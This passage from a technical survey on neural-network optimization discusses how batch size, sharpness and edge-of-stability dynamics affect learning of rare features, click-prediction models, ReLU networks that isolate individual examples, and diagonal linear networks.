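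Rare classes could reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that when some classes are much rarer than others, label noise also tends to be uneven, which would push SGD, but not GD, towards sharper solutions. This is still a prediction, and it concerns rare classes rather than rare features. If it holds, small batches could give sharper solutions than large batches on data with rare classes, and sharpness could not explain why large batches did worse on that data.

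## Rare features and click prediction

Rare features can affect large-batch training in two ways. When only a few examples depend on a weight, averaging over the whole dataset shrinks their share of the gradient. Full-batch training can therefore stay at a solution where the loss on those examples rises steeply as the weights change, while a small batch containing one of them would push the weights away from it. The same averaging also causes the slow learning described earlier, which does not involve sharp minima.

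### Steep fits to a few examples

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, worked out when SGD can stay at an interpolating solution. Every example's gradient is zero there, so the sampling noise vanishes at the solution and grows with the distance from it. They call the solution stable if the average squared distance from it stays bounded after a small push.

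Take a single weight. Let a be the average curvature of the examples' losses, and let s be the standard deviation of the curvature from one example to the next, which they call the non-uniformity. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 minus η times the curvature of the mini-batch. If SGD draws its b examples with replacement, the solution is stable when the average squared multiplier is at most 1:

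(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/b ≤ 1.

The first term alone gives the familiar limit a ≤ 2/η, and the second adds the effect of sampling. Wu and colleagues drew batches without replacement, which multiplies the second term by (n − b)/(n − 1) and so removes it for the full batch. For networks with many weights, they proved that a matrix version of the condition is sufficient for stability.

A simple illustration, which is not in their paper, applies this condition to a rare feature. Suppose a weight matters to a fraction p of the examples, each with curvature h along it, and has no effect on the rest. Suppose also that the same value of the weight fits all of them. Then a = ph and s² = p(1 − p)h², so the condition becomes

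(1 − ηph)² + η²p(1 − p)h²/b ≤ 1.

Expanding the square and dividing by ηph gives

h ≤ 2/(η(p + (1 − p)/b)).

For the full batch, the sampling term vanishes and the limit is 2/(ηp). The table shows the highest stable value of h for a step size of 0.1.

| Share of examples that use the weight | Batch of 1 | Batch of 100 | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | about 40 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 20 | about 1,820 | 20,000 |

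Moving from single examples to the full batch doubles the curvature that training can tolerate for the common feature and multiplies it by 1,000 for the rare one.

Suppose the rare feature has h = 1,000. With the full batch, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the solution by 1 − 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.9, so the weight moves smoothly towards the solution. With batches of 100, most batches do not contain the feature and do not change the weight. A batch with one such example has a multiplier of 1 − 0.1 × 1,000/100 = 0, which puts the weight exactly at the solution. With a batch size of 1, the multiplier is −99 whenever the example has the feature, so the weight moves to the other side of the solution and ends up 99 times as far away.

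This difference could easily fail to show up in the ordinary sharpness. The rare feature adds only ph = 1 to the curvature of the average loss, far below the limit of 20, so a common feature with a curvature of 15 would determine the largest eigenvalue. The non-uniformity along the rare weight, however, is about 32. An experiment on rare features would therefore have to measure both the average curvature and how the curvature varies between examples.

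Wu and colleagues showed the effect of non-uniform curvature across examples using two training examples and a loss with two minima, both with an average curvature of 2. At the first minimum, each example has a curvature of 2. At the second, one has a curvature of 0.2 and the other 3.8. GD with a step size of 0.7 converges to whichever minimum it starts near, since each step multiplies its distance from the minimum by −0.4. SGD with one example per step is also stable at the first minimum. At the second, each step multiplies the distance by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example, so the distance tends to grow until SGD escapes to the first minimum.

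Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on 1,000 images with a squared-error loss. On two classes of CIFAR-10, with a step size of 0.01, the non-uniformity was about 350 after full-batch training and about 100 with batches of 4. Smaller batches also gave lower sharpness, which the theory does not directly require. They attributed this to sharpness and non-uniformity being roughly proportional across their networks. Rare features could break that proportionality. In the one-weight example, the ratio of non-uniformity to sharpness is 1 when half the examples use the weight and about 32 when one in a thousand does.

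Another experiment used GD with a step size of 0.1 to train a network on 1,000 images of clothing plus 200 with random labels. The solution had a non-uniformity of 51.7. For SGD, the limit on non-uniformity is roughly √b/η, where b is the batch size and η is the step size. At the same step size, that limit is 100 for a batch of 100 and 20 for a batch of 4. As predicted, SGD stayed near the solution with a batch of 100 and left it within a few steps with a batch of 4. After the escape, test accuracy rose from 71.44 to 72.42 per cent. Full-batch training with a step size of 0.3 also escaped and reached 72.69 per cent, so the small batch was not the only way to improve accuracy.

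The table compares batch sizes at equal step sizes, which engineers seldom use. It also covers only whether training can stay at a solution, and full-batch training may never reach one with h = 20,000. Even if it does, a steep fit to rare examples may be correct. If a word appears in only ten messages but reliably marks them as spam, a good classifier should depend heavily on it. Wu and colleagues also constructed an example in which the flatter solution has the higher test error.

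### Common features limit the step size

Raising the step size in proportion to the batch size restores most of the constraint on rare features. If η = η₁b, the limit on h becomes

2/(η₁(bp + 1 − p)).

When bp is much smaller than 1, this is close to 2/η₁, the limit for single examples. With η₁ = 0.1 and b = 100, the step size is 10 and the limit for the rare feature is about 18, compared with 20 for single examples.

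Common features limit this scaling. If half the examples use a weight and each has a curvature of 1 along it, the average curvature is 0.5 and the step size has to stay below 4 for any batch size. The scaling therefore has to stop at a batch size of about 40. Full-batch training with a step size of 4 could still tolerate a rare-feature curvature of 500, which is 25 times the original limit. So large batches should tolerate steeper fits to rare features even after the step size is tuned for each batch size.

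Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, found the same two limits in a model of a vocabulary. Each word has its own row of d weights, and an example updates only the row of the word it contains. For a word with frequency p, plain SGD is stable if

1/η > (d + 2 − p)/(2b) + p/2.

The first term comes from sampling noise. It shrinks as the batch grows and is almost the same for every word. The second comes from the average curvature and does not depend on the batch size. All the words share one step size, so it has to stay below 2 divided by the frequency of the most common word.

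They calculated the effect for a vocabulary with realistic word frequencies and 64 weights per word, choosing each step size to leave the same small error at the end of training. As the batch size grew from 256 to 4,096, the step size for plain SGD rose from 3.8 to 28. At a batch size of 65,536 it was only 38, because the most common word now limited it.

In their model, a momentum of β raises the curvature limit on the step size by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at the usual value of 0.9. (The factor of 1.9 for full-batch training in the previous section applies to a version of momentum that does not multiply each new gradient by 1 − β.) At a batch size of 65,536, the step size with tuned momentum was 279 instead of 38.

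Momentum also raises the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. For plain SGD, the critical batch size is about 4(d + 2)/p_max, where p_max is the frequency of the most common word. With tuned momentum, it is about 4(d + 2)/√(p_max p_min), where p_min is the frequency of the rarest word. If the most common word is 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, momentum makes the critical batch size 100 times larger. Everett and Paquette saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on real text to predict each word from the one before it.

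These results concern the speed and stability of training, not whether large batches lead to solutions that generalize worse. But they suggest that comparing batch sizes without using momentum exaggerates the disadvantage of large batches on data with rare features.

### Slow learning of rare words

Many rare features have no steep fit. For example, the earlier weight that one example in a thousand uses could instead have h = 1, far below every limit in the table. Suppose the training set has 10,000 examples, ten of which contain the feature, and the step size is 0.1.

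With a batch size of 1, each of the ten examples reduces the remaining error in the weight by a tenth, so one epoch removes about 65 per cent of the error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In a batch of 100, averaging with the other 99 examples shrinks each contribution, and an epoch removes about 1 per cent. Full-batch training combines all ten contributions into one update, which removes 0.01 per cent. As with "zither" in the earlier example, the large-batch run falls behind at equal epochs for reasons unrelated to sharpness.

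Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how long full-batch training takes when the features are words. Their model predicts the next word from the current one, using a squared-error loss and a separate row of weights for each current word. The curvature along a row equals the frequency of its word. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word appears 1/k times as often as the most common one.

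The most common word limits the step size, so each step reduces the error for the k-th word by a fraction of only about 1/k. After t steps, training has learned roughly the t most common words and little about the rest. With a vocabulary of d words, Zipf's law means that those t words account for about log t/log d of the loss that training can remove. To leave only a fraction ε of that loss therefore takes roughly

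t = d^(1 − ε)

steps, ignoring constant factors. For a vocabulary of 32,000, that comes to about 180 steps to remove half of the loss, 11,000 to remove 90 per cent and 29,000 to remove 99 per cent. The number of steps for an accurate model grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary. Training on real web text with 32,000 tokens came close to the prediction.

Kunstner and Bach showed that full-batch training with a large vocabulary can fail to fit even the training data. Poor results are therefore not always due to overfitting, even though a larger vocabulary leaves fewer examples of each word. Kunstner and Bach also analyzed sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. The number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size.

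An earlier paper, *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), showed the same slow learning in neural networks. The researchers added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to the ten MNIST digit classes, which had about 5,000 images each. They made the new classes by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. Half the images were then in rare classes. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves.

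Raising the step size does not solve the problem because, as in the vocabulary model, it would make training unstable on the common classes. Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss did help SGD. Rare classes do not lag behind if the inputs of different examples barely overlap, because gradient descent then learns each example almost independently.

These experiments recorded only training loss and compared optimizers, not batch sizes. Kunstner and colleagues used full batches to show that the problem does not require sampling noise. When they trained a small GPT-2 language model with mini-batches, SGD also made little or no progress on the rarest words, so a smaller batch does not always fix the slow learning of rare words.

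### Large batches in click prediction

Companies that show ads use models to predict whether a user will click on an ad. The inputs are mostly identifiers, such as user and product IDs, and most identifiers are rare. The model stores an embedding for each identifier, a short list of weights that it passes to a small neural network. A model trained on Criteo, a public dataset of about 45 million ad displays, needs about 372 million embedding weights. The rest of a typical model has fewer than a million weights.

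Researchers usually score these models by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Small differences matter commercially, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, treat a gain of 0.1 percentage points as meaningful.

In *CowClip*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the usual ways of raising the step size work on such data. They trained a DeepFM model on Criteo with batches of 1,024 to 8,192. They repeated the test on a version of the data that kept only the three most common identifiers in each field, such as device type, and merged the rest into a fourth. The table shows the change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with a batch of 1,024.

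| Identifiers | Step size | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 4,096 | Batch of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unchanged | −0.15 | −1.35 | −3.21 |
| All | Square-root rule | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| All | Linear rule | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Three most common | Unchanged | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Three most common | Square-root rule | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Three most common | Linear rule | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

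With all identifiers included, performance fell by about 0.2 points at a batch size of 8,192, even with the scaled step sizes. Removing the rare identifiers almost eliminated this drop. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.012 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the most direct evidence that rare features widen the large-batch gap.

However, another table in the paper gives the 3.21-point drop as only 0.45 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Merging the rare identifiers also discarded a lot of useful information, lowering the AUC at the smallest batch from 80.76 to 74.97 per cent, so the simpler model's AUC may have had less room to fall. Zheng and colleagues did not measure sharpness, and they offered a different explanation for the gap.

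### Why the scaling rules fail

Their explanation depends on how often an identifier appears. A batch of b examples contains an identifier of frequency p with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ, which is about bp when the identifier is rare. An identifier that occurs ten times among 41 million examples appears in about ten batches per epoch, whether the batch size is 1,024 or 8,192. A very common identifier appears in every batch, so it gets an eighth as many updates with the larger batch size. Multiplying the step size by eight compensates for this, but it moves a rare identifier's embedding eight times too far. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept the step size for embeddings fixed.

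This argument fits Adam, the optimizer used in the paper, but not plain SGD. With SGD, a batch eight times larger shrinks each of the rare identifier's ten updates to an eighth of its size, and multiplying the step size by eight exactly offsets this. Adam largely cancels the shrinkage by rescaling the gradients. The paper's derivation leaves the shrinkage out, so it does not contradict the stability calculation, in which linear scaling suited rare features.

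The regularization penalty on large embeddings also needed adjusting, because larger batches apply it fewer times per epoch. Zheng and colleagues found that this led to overfitting, so they strengthened the penalty as the batch size grew. With this change and a fixed step size for the embeddings, they could raise the batch size to 4,096 without losing accuracy, but not to 8,192.

To go further, they limited the gradient of each identifier separately. The limit is the number of times the identifier occurs in the batch multiplied by the length of its embedding. If an identifier occurs three times and its embedding is 0.02 long, the method shortens any gradient longer than 0.06. A minimum value keeps the limit from becoming too strict for very short embeddings.

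With this method, called CowClip, DeepFM scored 80.86 per cent at a batch of 1,024, 80.97 at 8,192 and 80.90 at 131,072, all above the original 80.76. Training time on one processor fell from more than 12 hours to about ten minutes. At the largest batch, a single limit on the whole gradient gave only 77.24 per cent, while a fixed limit for each identifier gave 80.75, so most of the improvement came from treating identifiers separately. On Avazu, another public set of ad clicks, batches of up to 65,536 did not lower the score.

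These results show that engineers can use large batches despite rare features, at least in this range. A batch of 131,072 examples is only about 0.3 per cent of the Criteo data, so the noise is still far from that of full-batch training. The gap closed after changes to the step size, the penalty and the clipping. These changes were not meant to find flatter solutions, although clipping and a stronger penalty might have had that effect.

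Zhu and colleagues ran more than 7,000 experiments with 24 models for their benchmark. They used batches of 10,000 examples by default, reducing the size only when a processor ran out of memory, and reported that large batches usually trained faster and gave better results. But they reported this in a remark about tuning and gave no table comparing batch sizes. They also merged the rarest Criteo identifiers into a default value, using a threshold of either two or ten occurrences, which removed some of the features most likely to cause trouble. Their default step size was ten times the one Zheng and colleagues used at a batch of 1,024, so poorly chosen settings may account for some of the harm others have attributed to large batches.

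### Overfitting at the start of the second epoch

In click prediction, training for longer often fails to remedy slow learning, although it usually works elsewhere. In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) trained models on about 10 million examples from Alibaba's advertising system. Test AUC rose during the first epoch, then dropped abruptly when the second began. Image classifiers, by contrast, often train for hundreds of epochs and overfit gradually.

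The Alibaba data had about 22 million identifiers, more than twice the number of examples. One example can contain many identifiers because it includes the products a user has clicked on before. The rarer half of the identifiers made up only 2.5 per cent of all occurrences. The drop in the second epoch shrank when the researchers kept only the more common identifiers, and it disappeared when they left out the identifiers of individual products. In both cases the models became less accurate, so the rare identifiers were useful despite the overfitting they caused.

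The researchers suggested that the first epoch changes the embeddings of the training examples, making clicked and unclicked examples easier to separate. They proposed that the network above the embeddings quickly adapts to this difference at the start of the second epoch, although new examples do not share it. In support, they found that clicked and unclicked training examples suddenly became easier to tell apart when the second epoch began, while test examples did not. Freezing the upper network after the first epoch reduced the drop, and training only that network reproduced it.

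Batch size had no clear effect on the drop. Rare features caused severe overfitting here without making the large batch noticeably worse, which is evidence against a general claim that sparsity makes large batches more harmful. However, the test covered only the drop in the second epoch, and a large batch could still have reduced accuracy somewhat in the first.

The drop in accuracy after the first epoch does make comparisons at equal epochs more relevant in practice. With CIFAR-10, researchers could add epochs to give large-batch training as many steps as small-batch training. If accuracy falls after the first epoch, adding epochs is no longer a useful option, and large-batch training has to learn the rare identifiers in a single pass. Adam and CowClip's separate treatment of embeddings then matter more than they would if training could continue.

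### Comparing batches at the same training loss

Comparing runs at the same training loss can separate slow learning from the quality of the solution. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on an artificial task with some inputs that were always present and others that were usually zero. Some of the sparse inputs were useful and others were noise. At a training loss of about 0.3, the 95th percentile of the test loss stayed near 1.01 for batch sizes from 32 to 512. This percentile reflects how badly a model does on its hardest examples.

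The larger batch made the updates to the noisy sparse inputs smaller relative to those for the dense inputs, with the ratio falling from 0.33 to 0.21, but the network reached a similar test loss. This suggests that a large-batch gap measured after a fixed number of epochs can come mostly from differences in training progress. However, a small artificial task with batches of up to 512 is weak evidence about full-batch training on real data.

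None of these experiments varies feature rarity and batch size together while measuring both sharpness and test error. The Criteo comparison comes closest, but it lacks sharpness measurements. Repeating it at equal training loss, and measuring the curvature of the loss on individual examples along the embeddings of rare identifiers, would test whether large-batch training produces steeper fits to rare features. Replacing rare identifiers with equally informative common ones would also help, because it would remove rarity without making the prediction task harder.

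## ReLU networks on thinly covered data

In click prediction, rare features come from the data, but a network can create the same situation even when every feature is present in every example. If a neuron responds to only a few inputs, its weights affect the loss only on those examples. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) named this behavior neural shattering in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. In a follow-up, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) worked out which kinds of data allow it.

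### A neuron as a cut through the data

Both papers study networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons between the input and the output, trained with a squared-error loss. Each neuron computes

v · max(0, w·x − b),

where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. The network adds up these values and a constant. The inputs for which w·x = b form a flat cut through the input space, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. On one side of the cut the neuron outputs zero. On the other side, where the neuron is active, its output grows in proportion to the distance from the cut, with a slope of |v|‖w‖. Rescaling the two layers against each other changes v and w but leaves this slope alone.

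A limit on sharpness restrains these slopes, but very unevenly. Let p be the fraction of examples on a neuron's active side, m their average distance from the cut and x̄ their average position. At a solution that fits every example, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient, meaning the gradient of the network's output averaged over all the examples. Inactive examples contribute nothing to a neuron's entries in this average, so the entries are proportional to p and their squares to p². The algebra then gives

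sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 Σ |v|‖w‖ g, where g = p² m √(1 + ‖x̄‖²),

with the sum over all the neurons. The 1 comes from the network's constant.

The sum Σ |v|‖w‖ g is the weighted path norm. Since full-batch training can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, the weighted path norm there is at most

1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where R is the length of the longest input and L is the training loss. With a step size of 0.4 and a perfect fit, the limit is 2. (A neuron active on almost every example counts as if it were active on the few others, because it equals a linear function plus a neuron facing the other way.)

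Suppose two neurons differ only in the fraction p of examples on which they are active. If p is 0.5 for one and 0.05 for the other, p² is 0.25 and 0.0025, so the sharpness limit allows the rarely active neuron to be 100 times as steep. The same averaging effect allowed steep fits along a single rare weight, but here the network determines which examples a weight affects.

### One neuron for each example

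If four examples lie at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle of radius 1, a horizontal cut 0.5 above the center separates the top example from the other three. The top example is 0.5 beyond the cut, so a ReLU neuron that activates at the cut with a slope of 6 outputs 3 on that example and 0 on the others. Three more neurons can isolate the remaining examples in the same way. A fifth example at the center would be much harder to isolate, because any neuron that is active there is also active on at least two of the other four.

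On a sphere in any number of dimensions, one cut can always separate one example from the rest, as long as no two examples coincide. Liang and colleagues used this to build a network of at most n neurons that fits n examples exactly, whatever their labels. Apart from the constant, no weight in it affects more than one example. With suitable scaling, an example with label y contributes curvature of only (2 + y²)/n, in a direction of its own. If D is the size of the largest label, then

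sharpness ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n,

and without the constant the 1 disappears.

With 2,000 examples and labels between −3 and 3, the sharpness is at most 1.0055, while full-batch training with a step size of 0.4 is stable up to a sharpness of 5. The factor p² is 1/n², or one in four million, for every neuron, so the network's weighted path norm is at most about 0.002, against a limit of 2. These bounds hold even if the labels are random numbers, so on a sphere the stability condition cannot guarantee anything about new data.

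### From the center of a ball to its surface

Most data do not lie exactly on a sphere, but in high dimensions they can come close. If examples fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the share within 0.1 of the surface is 19 per cent in two dimensions, 65 per cent in ten and 99.5 per cent in fifty. A cut near the surface slices off a cap with few examples in it. According to the earlier paper by Liang and colleagues, the penalty weight for a cut at distance t from the center falls off near the surface roughly as

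g ≈ (1 − t)^(d+2),

where d is the number of dimensions. At t = 0.9, this is a thousandth in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten.

For data spread evenly through a ball, they proved that the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also proved that no guarantee covering all such solutions can shrink faster than about n^(−2/(d+1)). Even at that rate, halving the gap in fifty dimensions takes 47 million times as much data. Solutions with small weights, which weight decay favors, have a gap of about n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

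The later paper lets the data move gradually from the center to the surface. Its inputs point in random directions, and a parameter α controls their distance from the center so that a share ε^α lies within ε of the sphere. For these data, the lower bound on the gap is

n^(−2α/(d − 1 + 2α)).

The proof uses caps small enough to contain about one example each on average. By chance, a fixed share contain none, about 37 per cent if the average is exactly one. Two networks can then agree on every training example but take opposite values on the empty caps, and no training method can determine from the data which one is right.

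The table applies these formulas in five dimensions.

| α | Inputs within 0.1 of the sphere | Growth in data needed to halve the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 2.1 million times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 203 times |
| 1.5 | 3% | 5.0 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.6 times |

The upper bounds are much weaker, partly because the proof only counts the examples that fall in the outer shell. With α = 5, the guaranteed rate is n^(−0.14), while the lower bound is n^(−0.71). Both bounds get worse as the data concentrate near the sphere, but the actual rate remains uncertain. When Liang and colleagues trained networks on data with these four values of α, the error fell faster with more examples when α was larger, as the theory predicts.

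### Data on lines and planes

Whether a network can isolate examples easily depends on how the data are arranged, not only on the number of examples and dimensions. Suppose 2,000 examples lie along 20 lines through a 50-dimensional space. A cut meets each line at a single point, unless it misses the line or contains it. If it crosses one line near the middle, about half of that line's examples are on the active side, so at least one fortieth of the dataset is active. The factor p² is then at least 1/1,600, which is 2,500 times the value for a neuron that isolates a single example. Only examples near the ends of the lines are still easy to isolate.

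For data spread evenly over J flat pieces, each an m-dimensional ball, Liang and colleagues proved that the gap of any stable solution is at most about

J^(4/m) n^(−1/(2m+4)),

plus a smaller term. The exponent of n does not depend on the surrounding dimension d. For lines it is −1/6 whether the space has ten dimensions or 500.

The bound correctly shows which dimension matters, but it is far too loose to predict how well a network trained on a few thousand examples will do. The constant that multiplies it may still depend on d, and with 20 lines the factor J^(4/m) is 160,000. Ignoring the constant, the bound drops below 1 only after about 10³¹ examples.

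They propose a general principle, data shatterability, which says that the more easily flat cuts can split the data into many small groups, the less the stability condition restrains training. To measure this for round distributions, they use half-space depth, the smallest share of the data on one side of any cut through a given point. Depth is close to one half at the center of an evenly filled ball and close to zero at its surface. They caution that the measure works less well when some directions in the data matter more than others. For example, data along a line in a high-dimensional space has many low-depth points near the line's ends, but there are few distinct ways to cut it.

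### Equally sharp networks, very different errors

The theorems cover every network that satisfies the stability condition, including networks that gradient descent might never reach. To find out which ones gradient descent does reach, Liang and colleagues trained the same network on two datasets, each with 2,000 examples in 50 dimensions. One dataset was spread evenly over a sphere and the other along 20 random lines. The labels came from a fixed quadratic function plus noise with a variance of 1. Both runs started from the same weights and used full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.4.

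| | Sphere | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | around 5 | around 5 |
| Share of examples on which neurons were active | below 10% for most | 10 to 40% for many |
| Squared error against the noise-free function | 1.02 | 0.07 |

On the sphere, the network fitted the noise almost completely, so its error on the training inputs, measured against noise-free labels, was close to the noise variance. On the lines, it ignored most of the noise. The number of examples, the number of dimensions, the step size and the sharpness were the same in both cases, so sharpness cannot account for the difference. The error measures how much noise the network memorized, which is not quite the same as its accuracy on new inputs.

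The network trained on the sphere only partly resembles the construction with one neuron per example. Its neurons typically responded to up to 200 of the 2,000 examples instead of one, and its sharpness was near the limit instead of far below it. Liang and colleagues explain informally why rarely active neurons persist. Once such a neuron fits its few examples, their gradients vanish, and no other examples are on its active side to move its activation boundary back towards the rest of the data.

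The earlier experiments used less extreme data. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 512 noisy examples spread through a ten-dimensional ball, where the true function was linear. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness hovered around 2.2, as expected. The neurons ended up active on at most 10 per cent of the examples while keeping large weights, and the error was 1.105. A network trained with weight decay had an error of 0.055. It also used a smaller step size, 0.01, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. But a smaller step size allows much more sharpness, so anyone who credits flatness would not expect it to explain the lower error.

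In five dimensions, the error of plain full-batch training fell only as about n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5), so halving it would take less than four times as much data. Larger step sizes made the shattering worse. They force training toward flatter minima, and gradient descent reached them by making more neurons respond to only a few examples, while the weights of the neurons that were still active grew.

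An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests, but does not establish, that the geometry of the data affects how quickly a network memorizes label noise. They trained a network on 30,000 MNIST digits and on 30,000 random inputs with the same 784 dimensions, using noisy labels from the same function. The network fitted the label noise within a few hundred steps on the random inputs, but took thousands of steps to begin fitting it on the digits. Images of digits are strongly correlated and lie near low-dimensional shapes, whereas the random inputs lie close to a sphere. This may explain the difference, but the random input vectors were also about three times as long as the digit vectors, which makes gradients larger and could speed up memorization by itself.

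All these results concern networks with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. Cross-entropy could behave differently, because its curvature falls as a network becomes more confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) studies that case for one-dimensional inputs.

### Who gains at the edge of stability

The sphere and the lines differ in every example, whereas Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, compared groups of examples within one training set. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent, a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01. When the sharpness reached its limit of 200, they split the run into two branches. In one, they kept the step size the same,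 and training continued at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the step size, which raised the limit to 400 and let the sharpness climb again. They compared the branches when the step sizes in each had added up to the same total, so the second branch took twice as many steps.

They followed four groups of 50 examples. The first contained typical photographs close to the average of their class, the second contained photographs that resembled both classes, and the third contained typical photographs with the wrong label. The fourth contained atypical inputs, made by moving photographs away from the average of the opposite class by three times the difference between the two averages.

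The branch that stayed at the edge of stability reached a lower loss on atypical and mislabeled examples than the branch that left it, but a higher loss on typical and ambiguous ones. Holding the sharpness down therefore helped the network fit wrong labels and made it fit ordinary photographs less well, which is the opposite of what one would want from regularization.

Kwag and colleagues traced this to the sharpest direction in weight space. The swings that keep the sharpness near its limit also lower the loss for examples whose gradients point along that direction. Shortly after the onset, the squared cosine between a group's gradient and the sharpest direction was 0.68 for the atypical inputs, 0.47 for the mislabeled ones, and 0.02 for the typical photographs.

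Distance from the average was not enough to produce the effect. Moving the atypical inputs equally far, but each in its own random direction, largely removed the advantage, because their gradients partly cancel and no single direction stands out. In the unaltered photographs, the rank correlation between distance from the class average and alignment with the sharpest direction rose from −0.11 before the onset of the edge of stability to 0.39 at the edge, then turned negative again later in training.

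This limits how far the experiment supports the idea of neural shattering. Examples scattered over a sphere lie in many different directions, like the randomly displaced inputs that gained little. In a small two-dimensional test, Kwag and colleagues found rarely active neurons whether or not the displaced examples shared a direction, but these neurons fitted the displaced examples well only when the direction was shared. In that case, two neurons responded to at least three quarters of the displaced group and to at most 1.5 per cent of the other examples. They responded to a group rather than to one example each, and they became selective before training reached the edge of stability. A network can memorize examples that are easy to isolate, but the swings at the edge of stability favor only those that share a direction.

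The pattern also depended on the task. With cross-entropy, only the mislabeled examples gained, because the gradients from the atypical inputs shrank once the network fitted them. With five or ten classes, no group gained. Nearly all the experiments measured training loss, and the few measurements on test images came from a single random seed.

### Small batches on the same data

These experiments show that flatness does not protect full-batch training when the network can easily isolate examples. Neither paper on shattering used SGD to train its networks, so the experiments do not show that small batches would do better. Kwag and colleagues did repeat their branching experiment with batches of 128, and the atypical inputs again gained the most.

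Wu and Su (2023) proved in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD with a batch size of 1 can be stable at a solution that fits every example only if the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at most 2/η. In full-batch training, only the largest eigenvalue has to be at most 2/η. The memorizing network on the sphere has many small eigenvalues, so the difference should matter there.

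A calculation that is not in any of these papers shows how much the batch size changes the largest stable step size. If every label is 1 or −1 and we leave out the network's constant, each of the n examples contributes an eigenvalue of 3/n. The largest eigenvalue is then 3/n, so full-batch training can stay at the solution with any step size up to 2n/3, which is 1,333 for 2,000 examples. The eigenvalues add up to 3, so SGD with single examples can stay there only if the step size is at most 2/3. At a step size of 1, each update on an example would multiply the error along that example's direction by −2 and drive the weights away from the solution.

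At the step size of 0.4 used in the sphere experiment, though, SGD could also stay at this solution. With small batches, the limit on the step size does not rise with the number of examples, but memorization is still possible below that limit. Adding the constant back lowers the limit for full-batch training to about 2, which is still above 0.4, so full-batch training could stay at this solution too.

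Wu and Su also proved that stable solutions of both GD and SGD generalize well in two-layer ReLU networks. This is compatible with the sphere construction, because that construction depends on the thresholds b. Without thresholds, every cut passes through the center and leaves about half of an evenly covered sphere on each side, so no neuron can isolate a single example. Liang and colleagues get a bound of about n^(−1/4) in this case, which is consistent with Wu and Su's result. Wu and Su also proved that the full-batch condition can be too weak where the SGD condition is sufficient, but they proved this for a linear model, not for ReLU networks.

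## Two linear models with sparse solutions

Two models simpler than the ReLU networks of the previous section allow a direct comparison of GD and SGD, because the solution each method reaches from the same initial weights can be derived mathematically. The first is a regression with a sparse target, and the second is a single-neuron network that learns to copy its inputs. SGD finds the sparser solution in both, but that solution is not always the flatter one.

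### Two weights for each coefficient

The regression model comes from *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023). Like the earlier linear model with a sparse target, it is a diagonal linear network, meaning that each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. It can represent the same functions as ordinary regression, but training tends to reach different ones.

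The main experiment used 20 training examples with 30 inputs each. The inputs were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The target depended on only three of them and contained no noise. For such inputs, the expected squared error on a new example equals the squared distance between the learned and the true coefficients, so a low test loss requires finding the three relevant inputs.

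Training starts with every uᵢ at √2α and every vᵢ at 0, where the initial scale α is 0.1. All the coefficients are therefore 0 at first. If the steps are very small, uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant throughout training, and each coefficient ends at

βᵢ = α² sinh(2Gᵢ).

Here Gᵢ, the total push on the coefficient, is the sum over all steps of −η times the gradient with respect to βᵢ. The function sinh is approximately linear near zero and grows exponentially farther out. With a large α, small pushes are enough to fit the data, so each coefficient ends up roughly proportional to its push. With a small α, the pushes have to be large, so a coefficient that gets a somewhat larger push than the others ends up much larger.

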